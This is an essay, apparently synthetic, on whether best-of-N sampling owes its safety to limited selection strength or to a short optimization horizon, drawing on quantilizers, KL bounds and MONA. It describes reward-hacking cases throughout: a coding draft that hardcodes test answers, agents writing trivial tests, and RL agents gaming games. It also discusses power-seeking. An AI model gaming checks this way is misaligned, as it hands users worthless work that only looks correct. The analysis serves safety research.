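# Limited selection strength versus short horizon as the source of best-of-N sampling's safety

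## What best-of-N sampling does and what needs explaining

Best-of-N sampling is a way to get better output from a language model without retraining it. The system draws N outputs for the same request, a scorer rates each one, and the user receives the highest-rated one. Developers use it for mathematics, programming and chat, and in training new models.

Best-of-N sampling has a reputation in AI safety for being less risky than reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's internal parameters (its weights) over many rounds so that highly rated behaviour becomes more likely. The risks are reward hacking, where a system scores well in a way its designers would reject, and power-seeking, where a system gains resources, options or continued operation because these help with many goals. Two features of best-of-N could explain the reputation. It usually applies only a little selection, and it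 usually judges one output at a time. Which of these makes the method safer, if either does, matters in practice because developers now apply it to long tasks and with larger N.

### One run of the procedure

Suppose a user asks for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers, and the request includes three example lists with their medians. With N set to 8, the system sends the model the same request eight times. The model samples each draft randomly and independently, so the drafts differ. Suppose five mishandle lists of even length, two are correct, and one checks whether the input is one of the three examples and, if so, returns the median given in the request without computing it.

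A test suite now runs every draft on the three examples. One example has an even length, so the five faulty drafts fail and the other three get full marks. The system returns one of those three at random and discards the rest. The model's weights don't change, so the next request starts from the same place.

The *base model* is the probability distribution over outputs from which the system draws its candidates. The *scorer* ranks them. Here it is a test suite, but it can also be a reward model (a model trained to predict people's ratings), another language model or a person. *True quality* is how well a candidate does what the designers want, which here means working on every list. The scorer only approximates it. The draft that looks up its answers has a perfect score and almost no true quality, and the user has one chance in three of receiving it.

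*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) formalizes best-of-N sampling with a base policy, an imperfect reward model and a true reward that the designer does not know. Despite the name, the base policy may be a model that has already gone through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, so best-of-N can be applied to a heavily trained model as easily as to a raw one.

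If no two possible outputs have the same score, they can be numbered from lowest score to highest. Let $F_i$ be the base model's total probability for outputs 1 through $i$. The highest-scoring of N draws is at or below output $i$ exactly when all N draws are, which happens with probability $F_i^N$. Best-of-N sampling therefore selects output $i$ with probability $F_i^N - F_{i-1}^N$.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) applies this formula to an invented case with five possible outputs. Their base probabilities are 0.5, 0.3, 0.16, 0.035 and 0.005, and their true qualities are 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. The scorer ranks the first three in the correct order but puts the two rarest above them. The base model and scorer stay fixed while N varies. A single draw has an average true quality of 0.31. With eight draws, the average peaks at about 0.68, mostly because the third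 output, which is the best, is selected more than half the time. With a hundred draws, it falls to 0.29 because one of the two overrated outputs is almost always selected.

*Selection strength* here means how far selection moves the distribution of outputs away from the base model. It is measured in bits or nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound which implies that the average shift for best-of-N is at most log N, so eight draws give at most three bits.

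### Selection and control

An agent given the median request would instead write a first version, run it, read the error message, edit the file and run it again, until it submitted something or ran out of time. Each action would depend on the result of the previous one.

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) distinguishes these two ways of optimizing. A selection process can construct any of its candidates, gets feedback on each one and then outputs a single choice. Looking at one candidate does not change how good the next one is, and only the final output matters. Demski's example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which has sensors and actuators. It travels exactly one path, and every decision affects both the result and the options that remain. The coding agent is a controller in this sense because if it deletes a file at the third step, it has to manage without that file at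 the fourth.

Best-of-N sampling over single answers is close to the simplest selection process. Demski's most basic example of such a process is a filter, which accepts some candidates and rejects others. Demski thinks a filter has limited power because it allows only one iteration. Natural selection is far more powerful because it selects repeatedly.

The line between selection and control is not sharp, as Demski acknowledges. A chess program plays one game move by move, which is control, but it picks each move by searching through many candidates, which is selection. Effective controllers are also very often the product of a search. Reinforcement learning, for example, typically uses many rounds of feedback to build something that then acts as a controller. Comparing best-of-N with a trained agent is therefore not a clean comparison of selection with control.

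Developers also apply best-of-N directly to agents in two ways. *Run-level selection* lets the agent attempt the whole task N times and keeps the best complete run. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) points out that the scorer evaluates the runs only after they have all ended, so it cannot guide any action during them. *Turn-level selection* works inside a single run. In the version that Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, one model proposes four or eight candidates for the next action, a second model picks one, and the system executes only that one. The system then adds the result to the context and repeats the process at the next turn.

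Outside benchmarks, the turn-level version has a practical advantage, because run-level selection needs N copies of the environment and an agent working on somebody's own computer has only one.

### Hacks that take one step and hacks that take several

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, classifies reward hacking by the number of steps it needs. In the paper, a step ends with either a reward or a response from the environment that could affect the next action.

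In a single-step hack, one undesired action is enough to earn a high reward, as with the draft that looks up three medians or a chatbot's answer that agrees with whatever the user already believes. A multi-step hack needs at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. In one experiment, an agent writes test cases for a programming problem and then writes the code, which the environment checks partly against those same tests. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to write valid but trivial tests in the first step so that almost any code would pass them in the second. This hack needs both steps because easy tests alone don't earn the full reward, and poor code wouldn't earn it against good tests.

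How serious a hack looks does not determine whether it takes one step or several. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists exploits that range from padded answers and flattery to fabricated reasoning, rewritten test files and tampered logs. Padding an answer takes one step, while rewriting a test file may take one or several, depending on what the agent can already access.

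The *horizon* is the number of steps that count when an action is optimized, including the step at which the agent takes it. In the experiment with the tests, ordinary reinforcement learning has a horizon of two, because the reward for the code also counts towards the choice of tests. With a horizon of one, training gives the choice of easy tests no credit for the later reward it makes possible. Optimizing an action without regard to its later consequences is called *myopia*, and there are several kinds. Farquhar and colleagues state explicitly that myopic optimization does not address single-step hacks.

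Power-seeking depends fairly directly on horizon, because money, access or more running time are usually useful only later. Optimization that gives no weight to later steps does little to favour actions that secure them. This is why the worry is mainly about agents trained on long tasks, as in *power seeking agents will likely be developed*, a post on the forum LessWrong from May 2026. But the base model may already have power-seeking tendencies, whatever the horizon of the selection applied to it.

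### Why the safety claim is ambiguous

One of the clearer statements of the claim is a comment by the researcher davidad on Buck (2022), *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"*. People who rate answers make systematic mistakes, such as preferring an impressive confabulation to "I don't know". In ordinary text, sounding well reasoned is somewhat correlated with being coherent, and a model trained to predict such text keeps some of that correlation. Davidad argues that reinforcement learning puts pressure on the correlation until it breaks, while filtering finished outputs preserves it.

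Buck doubted that the difference was so large. In theory, reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the base model produces a reweighted version of the base model's distribution, and Buck saw no general reason why this should go wrong more often than best-of-N. Another commenter, Erik Jenner, wondered whether filtering seems safer only because "people basically never filter strongly enough" to match a fine-tuned model. LawrenceC argued similarly that reinforcement learning regularly finds sentences that are 30 or more nats out under the base model. Best-of-N would need about ten trillion draws to select that hard, which nobody does in practice, and LawrenceC did not think the result would clearly be safe.

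Jenner's question is a good one but does not go far enough, because best-of-N in ordinary use differs from training an agent in horizon as well as selection strength. A person who picks the best of eight drafts selects weakly and looks at one output at a time, whereas a developer who trains an agent on long tasks selects strongly and gives early actions credit for later results. If the agent hacks more, either difference could be the reason.

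*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) reports that language models trained with reinforcement learning in four environments with built-in loopholes often learned to exploit them. This is a good reason to worry about such training, but it doesn't show whether weaker selection in the same environments, or a shorter horizon, would have avoided the problem.

It helps to vary selection strength and horizon separately, and current practice already does so. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) took five complete runs by GPT-5.5 for each task in Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark of long command-line tasks. A second model compared the runs and submitted the best one. This raised the success rate from 83.1% to 86.5%, while a perfect scorer would have reached 92.1%. The selection is weak, at most 2.3 bits per task, but it applies to whole runs, so an early action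 can be selected for its effects twenty actions later.

| | Short horizon: one output at a time | Long horizon: a whole run of actions |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak selection** | Choosing the best of eight drafts of one function | Choosing the best of five complete agent runs, as Kwok and colleagues did |
| **Strong selection** | Choosing among a million or more drafts of one function, or reinforcement learning on single answers | Reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps |

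The usual comparison is between the top left cell and the bottom right. The two explanations make different predictions about the other two cells. If weak selection provides the safety, choosing among five agent runs should be nearly as safe as choosing among eight drafts, and reinforcement learning on single answers should be dangerous. If the short horizon provides it, reinforcement learning on single answers may produce many single-step hacks but should not reward schemes that need several steps, while choosing among even five agent runs could select such a scheme, provided that one of the runs contains it.

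Turn-level selection fits none of the cells well. Each choice applies only weak selection, but a run contains many choices, and their combined strength has to be calculated separately. The horizon is also unclear. Bhandari and colleagues prompted their selector to pick the action most likely to make genuine progress on the task, which requires a judgement about the future even though it concerns a single action.

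Both explanations may miss the main cause. Wahi stresses that a small shift in the distribution can concentrate it on an exploit that was already likely under the base model, and that retraining, selection and prompting do not form an "unconditional safety ladder". In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Adam Jermyn makes a related point about quantilizers, agents that pick at random from the top fraction of a base distribution, ranked by a utility function. He thinks a quantilizer has little safety advantage over the model it samples from, because whatever makes it more powerful also makes it more dangerous.

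There are three views of best-of-N's safety. According to the first, it carries less risk because sampling N outputs can make any given output at most N times as likely as it was under the base model, so hacks that were rare enough stay rare. The second attributes the lower risk to the short horizon, because a scorer that judges each output separately gives an action no credit for what it makes possible later. According to the third, neither feature protects very much, and the risk depends mainly on what the base model was already likely to produce.

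## The case for limited strength

The case for limited strength starts from the fact that best-of-N sampling can't make any output more than N times as likely as it was under the base model. The method can only return an output that it has drawn, and an output with probability $p$ under the base model appears at least once in N independent draws with probability $1-(1-p)^N$, which is at most $Np$.

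### The N-fold ceiling

Suppose that one in a thousand of the base model's outputs is harmful, and that the scorer prefers harmful outputs to all others. This is the worst possible scorer, because the system returns a harmful output whenever it draws one. With 16 draws this happens 1.6% of the time ($1-0.999^{16}$), so harm stays fairly rare even with this scorer. With 1,000 draws it happens 63% of the time, and the ceiling is 1,000 times 0.1%, or 100%, so it no longer rules anything out.

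The argument is the same whether $p$ is the probability of a single output or the total probability of a class of outputs, such as all programs that delete the user's files.

The exact selection probability, $F_i^N - F_{i-1}^N$, gives the same ceiling and also shows which outputs come close to it. With $F_i$ again standing for the base model's total probability for the $i$ lowest-scoring outputs, it factors as

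$$F_i^N - F_{i-1}^N = (F_i - F_{i-1})\left(F_i^{N-1} + F_i^{N-2}F_{i-1} + \dots + F_{i-1}^{N-1}\right).$$

The first bracket is the output's probability under the base model. The second is its *density ratio*, the factor by which selection multiplies that probability. This ratio is a sum of N terms, none greater than 1, so it cannot exceed N. It gets close to N only for rare outputs near the top of the ranking, and it falls quickly further down. With 16 draws, selection makes a rare output in the middle of the ranking about 2,000 times less likely.

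The ceiling on selection strength limits good outputs as well as bad ones. If the base model finds a correct proof once in a thousand attempts, a perfect scorer with 16 draws still delivers one only 1.6% of the time. Huang and colleagues prove a more general limit. Let $C$ be the density ratio of an ideal policy to the base model, averaged over the ideal policy's outputs. $C$ is high when the best answers are ones the base model rarely gives. For any method that works by sampling and scoring, there are cases where the loss of true quality is at least a quarter of $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, where $\varepsilon^2$ is the scorer's mean squared error. Weak selection therefore sacrifices quality, most of all on problems where the base model rarely produces good answers.

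### The average shift

The density ratio varies across outputs, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence summarizes it by averaging the ratio's logarithm over the selected outputs. For best-of-N, the usual formula in nats is $\ln N - (N-1)/N$.

To derive it, give each output a percentile $v$ between 0 and 1 according to its score. If no single output has a noticeable probability of its own, one draw from the base model is equally likely to land at any percentile. The best of N draws lands at or below $v$ with probability $v^N$, so its density at $v$ is $Nv^{N-1}$. This is also the density ratio, since the base model's density is 1 everywhere. Averaging the logarithm gives

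$$\int_0^1 Nv^{N-1}\ln\!\left(Nv^{N-1}\right)dv = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

Many papers used this formula as if it were exact, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is an upper bound. In their simplest counterexample, a model has two possible outputs, each with probability one half, and the scorer rates one higher. When N is large, best-of-N returns the higher-scoring output almost every time. That output's probability can at most double, so the true KL divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit.

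An output with substantial probability occupies a whole interval of percentiles. The formula gives the top of that interval a higher density ratio than the bottom, but the output has only one ratio. The proof by Beirami and colleagues shows that each output contributes no more to the true divergence than the integral over its interval. These integrals add up to the formula, so the formula is an upper bound on the true divergence.

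In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) proves the same bound in a different way. For N independent exponential random variables, the divergence between their maximum and any one of them is exactly $\ln N - (N-1)/N$. Any set of scores behaves like an increasing function of such variables, and applying a function to two distributions can't increase the divergence between them. This proof also covers scorers that give different outputs the same score, as test suites usually do. The formula is exact if scores vary continuously and no two outputs share one.

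The formula's error depends on the request. Beirami and colleagues show that it is at most $2N(N-1)\delta$, where $\delta$ is the probability of the base model's most likely output. For a long essay, $\delta$ is tiny and the formula is nearly exact. For "What is the capital of France?", which has very few plausible answers, the formula is well above the true value by about 20 draws. It errs on the safe side, because the real selection is never stronger than the formula suggests.

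| N | log₂ N (bits) | KL bound (nats) | KL bound (bits) | Maximum density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 4 |
| 16 | 4.00 | 1.84 | 2.65 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 5.91 | 8.52 | 1,000 |

In best-of-N sampling, log₂ N is the logarithm of the maximum density ratio, so it describes the output whose probability increases by the largest factor. KL divergence is the average log ratio over selected outputs and is lower by up to 1.44 bits for large N. Writers on best-of-N often use the two interchangeably.

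The gap between log N and the actual shift from the base model is much larger in some variants of best-of-N sampling. Soft best-of-N picks one of the N candidates at random, with better odds for higher scores, and approximates a fixed target distribution. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) proves that the shift can't substantially exceed the target's divergence from the base model, however many candidates the system draws. Log N can therefore overstate the shift by any amount.

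### Why a small average is not enough

A low KL divergence is a much weaker guarantee than a low ceiling on the density ratio. In the earlier example, where the harmful output has a base probability of 0.1%, best-of-16 has a divergence of at most 1.84 nats and returns the harmful output at most 1.6% of the time. Another distribution with a divergence of 1.84 nats could put 36% of its probability on the harmful output and leave the relative odds of everything else unchanged. Its divergence stays low because KL is an average, and most of the outputs it selects have probabilities close to their base values. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (2025) includes a general inequality that bounds the probability of an event from its base probability and the KL divergence. That bound is looser still and allows about 50% here.

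The problem gets worse when the scorer's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge values are rare but not exponentially rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the base model's scores are heavy-tailed, some policy has an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model. One such policy raises the probability of exceeding a very high score $t$ to $c/t$. Its average score is then at least about $c$, and its divergence shrinks to zero as $t$ grows. If the high scores come from errors, true quality need not improve at all.

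A ceiling on the density ratio rules out this construction, because it limits the average of any non-negative error to N times its average under the base model. In practice the danger may not arise soon. Kwa and colleagues found that scores from two open reward models looked mostly light-tailed, though they expect future sources of reward could differ.

Mroueh's results show how the average and the maximum are related. The Rényi divergences are a family of measures with a parameter $\alpha$, and a higher $\alpha$ gives more weight to the largest density ratios. For best-of-N, Mroueh bounds them by

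$$\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln\frac{N^{\alpha}}{\alpha(N-1)+1}.$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, this becomes the KL formula, and as $\alpha$ goes to infinity, it becomes $\ln N$, the logarithm of the ceiling. The ceiling is what matters for rare disasters, and best-of-N has one for any scorer and any base model.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), analyzed the benefits of such a ceiling before language models made best-of-N popular. Taylor's 2016 paper *Quantilizers* is about powerful agents in general. It starts with the expected utility maximizer, an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected value according to its utility function. If the function leaves out something that people care about, the maximizer has no reason to protect it. MIRI's announcement post, *New paper*, gives the example of an agent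 whose task is to make money on the stock market and which is indifferent to whether it causes a crash.

A *q-quantilizer* starts from a base distribution $\gamma$ over actions, such as the distribution of actions a person might take. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction $q$ of the probability and picks from it at random. An action $a$ inside the top fraction gets probability $\gamma(a)/q$, and an action outside it gets zero. An action that straddles the boundary gets the remaining probability.

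In Wahi's five-output example, a quantilizer with $q$ = 0.1 makes the two overrated outputs ten times as likely, raising their probabilities to 5% and 35%. The remaining 60% goes to the best output, which ranks next and falls only partly within the top 10% of the base distribution.

Taylor's main theorem is about cost. Let $c(a)$ be any function that assigns each action a cost of zero or more. It stands for the harm that the utility function leaves out, and nobody needs to know what it is. Since the quantilizer's probability $Q(a)$ is never more than $\gamma(a)/q$,

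$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{\gamma(a)}{q}\,c(a) \;=\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c].$$

The expected cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is therefore at most ten times that of an action drawn at random from the base distribution, and that of a 0.01-quantilizer is at most a hundred times.

Among all strategies with this guarantee, the quantilizer achieves the highest expected utility. To see why, suppose a strategy $P$ keeps its expected cost within $1/q$ times the base distribution's for every cost function. For the function that assigns a cost of 1 to action $a$ and 0 to all others, the guarantee becomes $P(a) \le \gamma(a)/q$. The same holds for every action, so the guarantee is equivalent to requiring that the density ratio be at most $1/q$.

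The best strategy under the ceiling is the quantilizer, which gives the best action as much probability as its limit allows, then does the same for the next best, and so on until the probability runs out. Any other strategy gives some probability to one action while a better action is still below its limit, so moving probability to the better action would raise expected utility.

### The same ceiling with a different shape

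The proof of the cost theorem uses only the quantilizer's ceiling, so it also applies to best-of-N, with N in place of $1/q$. For every non-negative cost function, the expected cost of best-of-N is at most N times that of a single draw from the base model. Best-of-16 and a 1/16-quantilizer have the same guarantee, but they spread their probability differently. The quantilizer multiplies the probability of everything in the top sixteenth by 16 and drops the rest. Best-of-16 multiplies the probability by 16 only at the very top, by about 6 at the edge of the top sixteenth, and by 3.3 at the 90th percentile. The multiplier reaches zero only at the bottom.

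| With continuous scores | Best-of-16 | 1/16-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum density ratio | 16 | 16 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 1.84 | 2.77 |
| Average percentile of the selected output | 94.1 | 96.9 |
| Chance of selecting from outside the top sixteenth | 36% | 0% |

A quantilizer doesn't take more compute to run than best-of-N. Beirami and colleagues analyse a procedure they call rewind-and-repeat, which draws outputs until one reaches a fixed score and returns that one. If a fraction $q$ of the base model's outputs reach the score, this is a $q$-quantilizer. It needs $1/q$ draws on average and has a KL divergence of $\ln(1/q)$. However, the designers must know in advance which score marks off the top fraction, whereas best-of-N needs only a ranking of the candidates.

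There is a general link between the ceiling and the number of draws. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) cites von Neumann's result that sampling can exactly reproduce any distribution whose density ratio is at most some number M. The procedure draws an output, accepts it with probability equal to its density ratio divided by M, and otherwise draws again. This takes M draws on average. A ceiling on the density ratio is thus close to a limit on the number of draws, and a developer who can make only a few draws has a low ceiling whether or not safety was the aim.

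Which shape is better depends on how strength is measured. The quantilizer gets the highest score for a given maximum density ratio, but best-of-N does better for a given KL divergence. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-N Sampling* shows that best-of-N offers essentially the best possible trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, which is how often its output beats one from the base model. Best-of-N is also a little safer in extreme cases. In the example with the harmful output at 0.1%, a 1/1,000-quantilizer with the worst possible scorer would select that output every time, compared with 63% of the time for best-of-1,000.

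### Why the guarantee covers long tasks

The cost theorem is unusually general for a safety argument. It holds for every cost function, so the designers don't have to foresee, detect or write down what could go wrong. It also holds for every scorer, even a deliberately corrupted one. The designers only have to believe that the base model seldom does anything terrible.

The theorem also applies regardless of how long an output takes to produce. An "output" can be a sentence, a program or the full record of an agent that worked for six hours. If a scheme of several coordinated steps turns up in one run out of 10,000, choosing the best of five complete runs will submit it in at most one task out of 2,000. This limit holds even if the scorer judges only the final result, and so gives early steps full credit for what they make possible. On this view, a long horizon does no harm by itself, because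 selection cannot build a scheme that the base model would almost never have carried out.

The same reasoning extends to power-seeking. MIRI's post considers a superintelligent system with a default incentive to seize resources. A quantilizer is less likely to choose policies that do this if they are improbable under the base distribution. The post makes a similar point about delegation. An agent that aims only for a good enough result might build a maximizer to get it, since maximizers are very effective. A quantilizer will usually avoid this if building a maximizer is rare under the base distribution.

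Reinforcement learning has no comparable ceiling built in. Developers often train with a penalty on KL divergence, and the ideal policy under that penalty multiplies each output's probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the output's score and $\beta$ is the size of the penalty. An output with an extremely high score gets an enormous factor. Mroueh points out that most reward models can give unlimited scores by construction, so the factor may have no maximum.

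Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so an extremely high score counts no more than any other score that ranks first. In the ideal case, this is nearly the only difference between best-of-N and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Replacing the score $r$ with the logarithm of its percentile, $\ln v$, and setting $\beta$ to $1/(N-1)$ turns the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ into $v^{N-1}$, which is the density ratio of best-of-N up to a constant. *BoNBoN Alignment* establishes more generally that best-of-N matches RLHF after a suitable increasing transformation of the reward.

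This supports the case for limited strength, because it suggests that the two methods differ mainly in how strongly they optimize and how they treat extreme scores. It also fits Buck's doubt that reinforcement learning is worse in kind. But the equivalence holds for the policy that training would reach if it solved its optimization problem perfectly. Real training changes weights step by step and may reach a different policy, which was roughly davidad's worry.

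The argument depends on the base model rarely causing harm, because a limit of sixteen times the base model's rate of harm is no reassurance when that rate is already high. It also treats the whole task as one choice. MIRI's post notes Taylor's own finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and an agent that selects again at every turn is in a similar position.

### When quantilizing is the right response

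Even for a single choice with a sound base distribution, a limit on the density ratio is not always the best protection. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, works out when it is. Carey splits true performance into an explicit reward $U$, which the agent can see, and an implicit reward $I$, which the designers left out. The base distribution comes from human demonstrations. Carey assumes only that $I$ lowers the demonstrators' performance by at most $k$ on average, since they may forget to mention a requirement but mostly respect it in their own behaviour. The strategy with the best guaranteed performance then depends on how wrong the explicit reward can be in each direction.

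Quantilizing is right when the explicit reward may overrate an action badly but can underrate it only by a limited amount. In the simplest case, $I$ is never positive, so the hidden loss is a non-negative cost. Taylor's theorem then applies and guarantees that a $q$-quantilizer achieves an average of at least $\mathbb{E}_Q[U] - k/q$. Reward hacking often fits this pattern, since a program that passes the tests may be worthless, but one that fails them is seldom excellent.

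Stronger selection doesn't necessarily give a better guarantee than imitation. Pure imitation of the demonstrators guarantees $\mathbb{E}_\gamma[U] - k$, where $k$ is their average hidden loss, so a quantilizer does better only if it raises the explicit reward by more than $k(1/q - 1)$. With $q$ = 1/16, the gain has to exceed $15k$. For best-of-N, it has to exceed $(N-1)k$. This is hard to achieve if the base model is already somewhat careless, and few people who run best-of-16 will have checked whether their gain is large enough.

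If no action can be worse than its explicit reward suggests by more than a fixed amount $c$, quantilizing is a mistake. Plain optimization guarantees $\max U - c$ and imitation guarantees $\mathbb{E}_\gamma[U] - k$, and the larger of these is always the best available guarantee. The quantilizer does worse because the actions it discards could have large hidden benefits. Those benefits would make the demonstrations acceptable on average even if every action the quantilizer keeps loses the full $c$. The quantilizer would then have as much hidden loss as the optimizer and a lower explicit reward. For example, if choosing a bad draft would at worst waste a minute of the user's time, one might as well take the draft with the highest score.

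If the hidden part can be arbitrarily good or arbitrarily bad, only imitation has any guarantee. The demonstrators may sometimes do great harm and sometimes great good, so that the two roughly cancel. Any strategy that departs from their distribution could keep the harm and lose the good. MIRI's post lists this as a known weakness of quantilizers, which do badly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. An agent with wide powers in the real world could easily be in this position, and Carey's result would then favour a single draw from the base model over even the best of two.

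Carey also tested quantilizers on three modified games. In Mountain Car, the explicit reward was how far right the car was, but the real aim was to reach the finish quickly. In Hopper, the explicit reward was for making a simulated one-legged robot lean forward, but the real aim was to keep it upright and moving forward. In Video Pinball, the explicit reward was the ordinary score, but the true reward subtracted a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers. To build the quantilizers, Carey ranked recorded human games by explicit reward and trained a neural network to imitate the top fraction. For comparison, one agent imitated all the games and another used reinforcement learning to maximize the explicit reward.

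The reinforcement learning agents gamed all three tasks. One car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent kept the ball bouncing between the bumpers. The quantilizers achieved a higher true reward than these agents in every game. Compared with plain imitation, the quantilizer that imitated the top 1% did clearly better in Hopper, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse in Mountain Car and Video Pinball. Video Pinball was the only game in which the hidden reward had an upper limit and the theoretical guarantee applied.

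These experiments bear on horizon as well as strength, because Carey ranked complete games. The quantilizers and the reinforcement learning agents both had an objective that covered many steps, but only the reinforcement learning agents, which were under strong optimization pressure, exploited its flaws so thoroughly. This is expected if limited strength is the source of safety. But the comparison is confounded, because the quantilizers learned from human players who mostly weren't trying to cheat, while the reinforcement learning agents had no human games to imitate. The good behaviour may have come more from the demonstrations than from the limit on selection. Plain imitation also did well, which supports this explanation.

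## The case for a short horizon

The case for a short horizon is that the scorer rates each draft only as an answer to the current request, so no draft gains from what it would make possible afterwards. Suppose one of eight drafts would make the user's next request easier to satisfy. That draft ranks no higher for it. Selection therefore doesn't favour a scheme that needs two answers to succeed, even with a million drafts.

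### Three kinds of myopia

Writers on AI safety use "myopia" for at least three properties. One is *step myopia*, in which optimization ignores later steps of the same task, so the agent picks each action for its immediate reward. In reinforcement learning, this means setting the discount factor, the number that multiplies a reward for every step of delay, to zero.

*Episode myopia* is looser. An episode is the stretch of activity over which training adds up reward, such as one game of chess or one coding task. An episode-myopic chess player may sacrifice a queen for an advantage thirty moves later, but it gives no weight to the next game.

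A *near-sighted scorer* measures only early results. For example, a shop might rate its sales chatbot by whether customers buy something today and never check how many return next month. Near-sightedness is a property of the measurement, and it isn't obviously safe, because the scorer gives no credit for schemes that succeed next month but also doesn't count any harm that appears then. It may therefore favour a pushy chatbot that drives away regular customers.

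### Where best-of-N gets its horizon

Best-of-N sampling does not by itself guarantee a short horizon. Suppose a company asks a model for 1,000 business plans and keeps the one with the highest forecast profit over ten years. The company makes only one selection, which applies at most ten bits of selection pressure, but the horizon is ten years. A plan to buy the only supplier of some part and then raise prices for competitors gets full credit in year one for the profits forecast for year four.

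The horizon of best-of-N depends on how much activity each candidate contains and how far ahead the scorer looks. Both are small when the candidates are eight drafts of a median function and the scorer is a suite of three tests. The sampling procedure doesn't limit either one, so both can be large when the candidates are complete agent runs or business plans.

Episode myopia can also fail if selection acts on whole systems. A developer might run twenty versions of an assistant for a month and keep the one with the most returning users. Even if each version's training covered only single conversations, this choice favours whatever brings people back, including behaviour in one conversation that makes users more likely to start another.

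*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrates this effect with a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past self. Defecting raises the agent's reward by 0.5 now and lowers it by 1 at the next step. Always cooperating averages 0 and always defecting averages −0.5, but a step-myopic agent should defect every time. A simple learner with a discount factor of zero almost always defected.

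The experimenters then added an outer loop, training many such learners in parallel and periodically replacing the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. In large populations the agents often learned to cooperate with their future selves, although each learner still had a discount factor of zero. Each round of selection was weak, since copying only doubled the share of the best fifth, but there were many rounds.

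This happens partly because an outer loop can reward results over a longer period than the learner inside it. But cooperation appeared even when the loop acted after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the loop also responds to a correlation, since an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated a step ago and is now receiving the benefit. Agents trained with a different algorithm, Q-learning, kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, even with no outer loop and a discount factor of zero. A discount factor of zero therefore does not by itself ensure myopic behaviour.

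One remedy is to rotate the learners through copies of the environment, so that a different learner gets the benefit of each cooperative act. This brought cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma close to the level without an outer loop, except in some small populations where cooperation still reached 20%. Rotation did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where the outer loop had made users' interests drift faster.

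Ordinary best-of-N doesn't change the model, so it has no such loop. A loop appears when developers use results from many episodes to decide which model, prompt or memory file to keep.

### MONA's objective

A purely step-myopic agent would be useless for most long tasks, because it would never do preparatory work. MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, tries to keep the usefulness of planning without optimizing over later steps. If $r_i$ is the reward at step $i$ and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, ordinary reinforcement learning picks the action at step $i$ to maximize

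$$r_i + \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots\right],$$

while MONA maximizes

$$r_i^I + r_i^A.$$

Here $r_i^I$ is the immediate reward and $r_i^A$ is the *approval*, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. MONA thus optimizes each step myopically but uses a far-sighted overseer to score the actions.

In a post about the paper, Farquhar and colleagues distinguish "foresight-via-optimization" from "foresight-via-reward". In the first, training reinforces, through trial and error, early actions that lead to high reward later, whether or not anyone understands why they work. In the second, an early action gets credit only if the overseer expects it to help. An agent trained the second way has no incentive to learn an obscure preparatory move, because the move gets no reward when the agent makes it.

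For this to work, approval must not depend on what the action actually leads to. The overseer can ask the agent for an explanation, commission months of research or set up a prediction market, but can't let the agent finish the task and then grade the early steps by the result.

The company with 1,000 business plans meets this condition in one respect, because it chooses a plan without waiting ten years to see the results. But each plan is an enormous step. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to use steps no larger than they can evaluate accurately, and few people can accurately evaluate a ten-year plan chosen over 999 others for its forecast.

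An agent trained with MONA can do better than imitation, but it will usually earn less measured reward than an agent with a full horizon. If approval equals the future reward that an expert would go on to earn, the agent provably earns at least as much as the expert from any state. But it would probably never learn a move like the 37th that the Go program AlphaGo played in one game against Lee Sedol. Experts at first took that move for a blunder, and no overseer would have approved of it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues accept this loss for future systems with strongly superhuman abilities, and in 2025 they thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time.

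### Which later states the agent has reason to control

The theoretical argument for MONA uses a causal influence diagram, a graph in which arrows show what affects what and certain nodes mark the agent's decision and its utility. An agent has a *control incentive* on a variable if it could get more utility by controlling that variable. In a diagram with one decision, this incentive can exist only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through the variable to a utility node.

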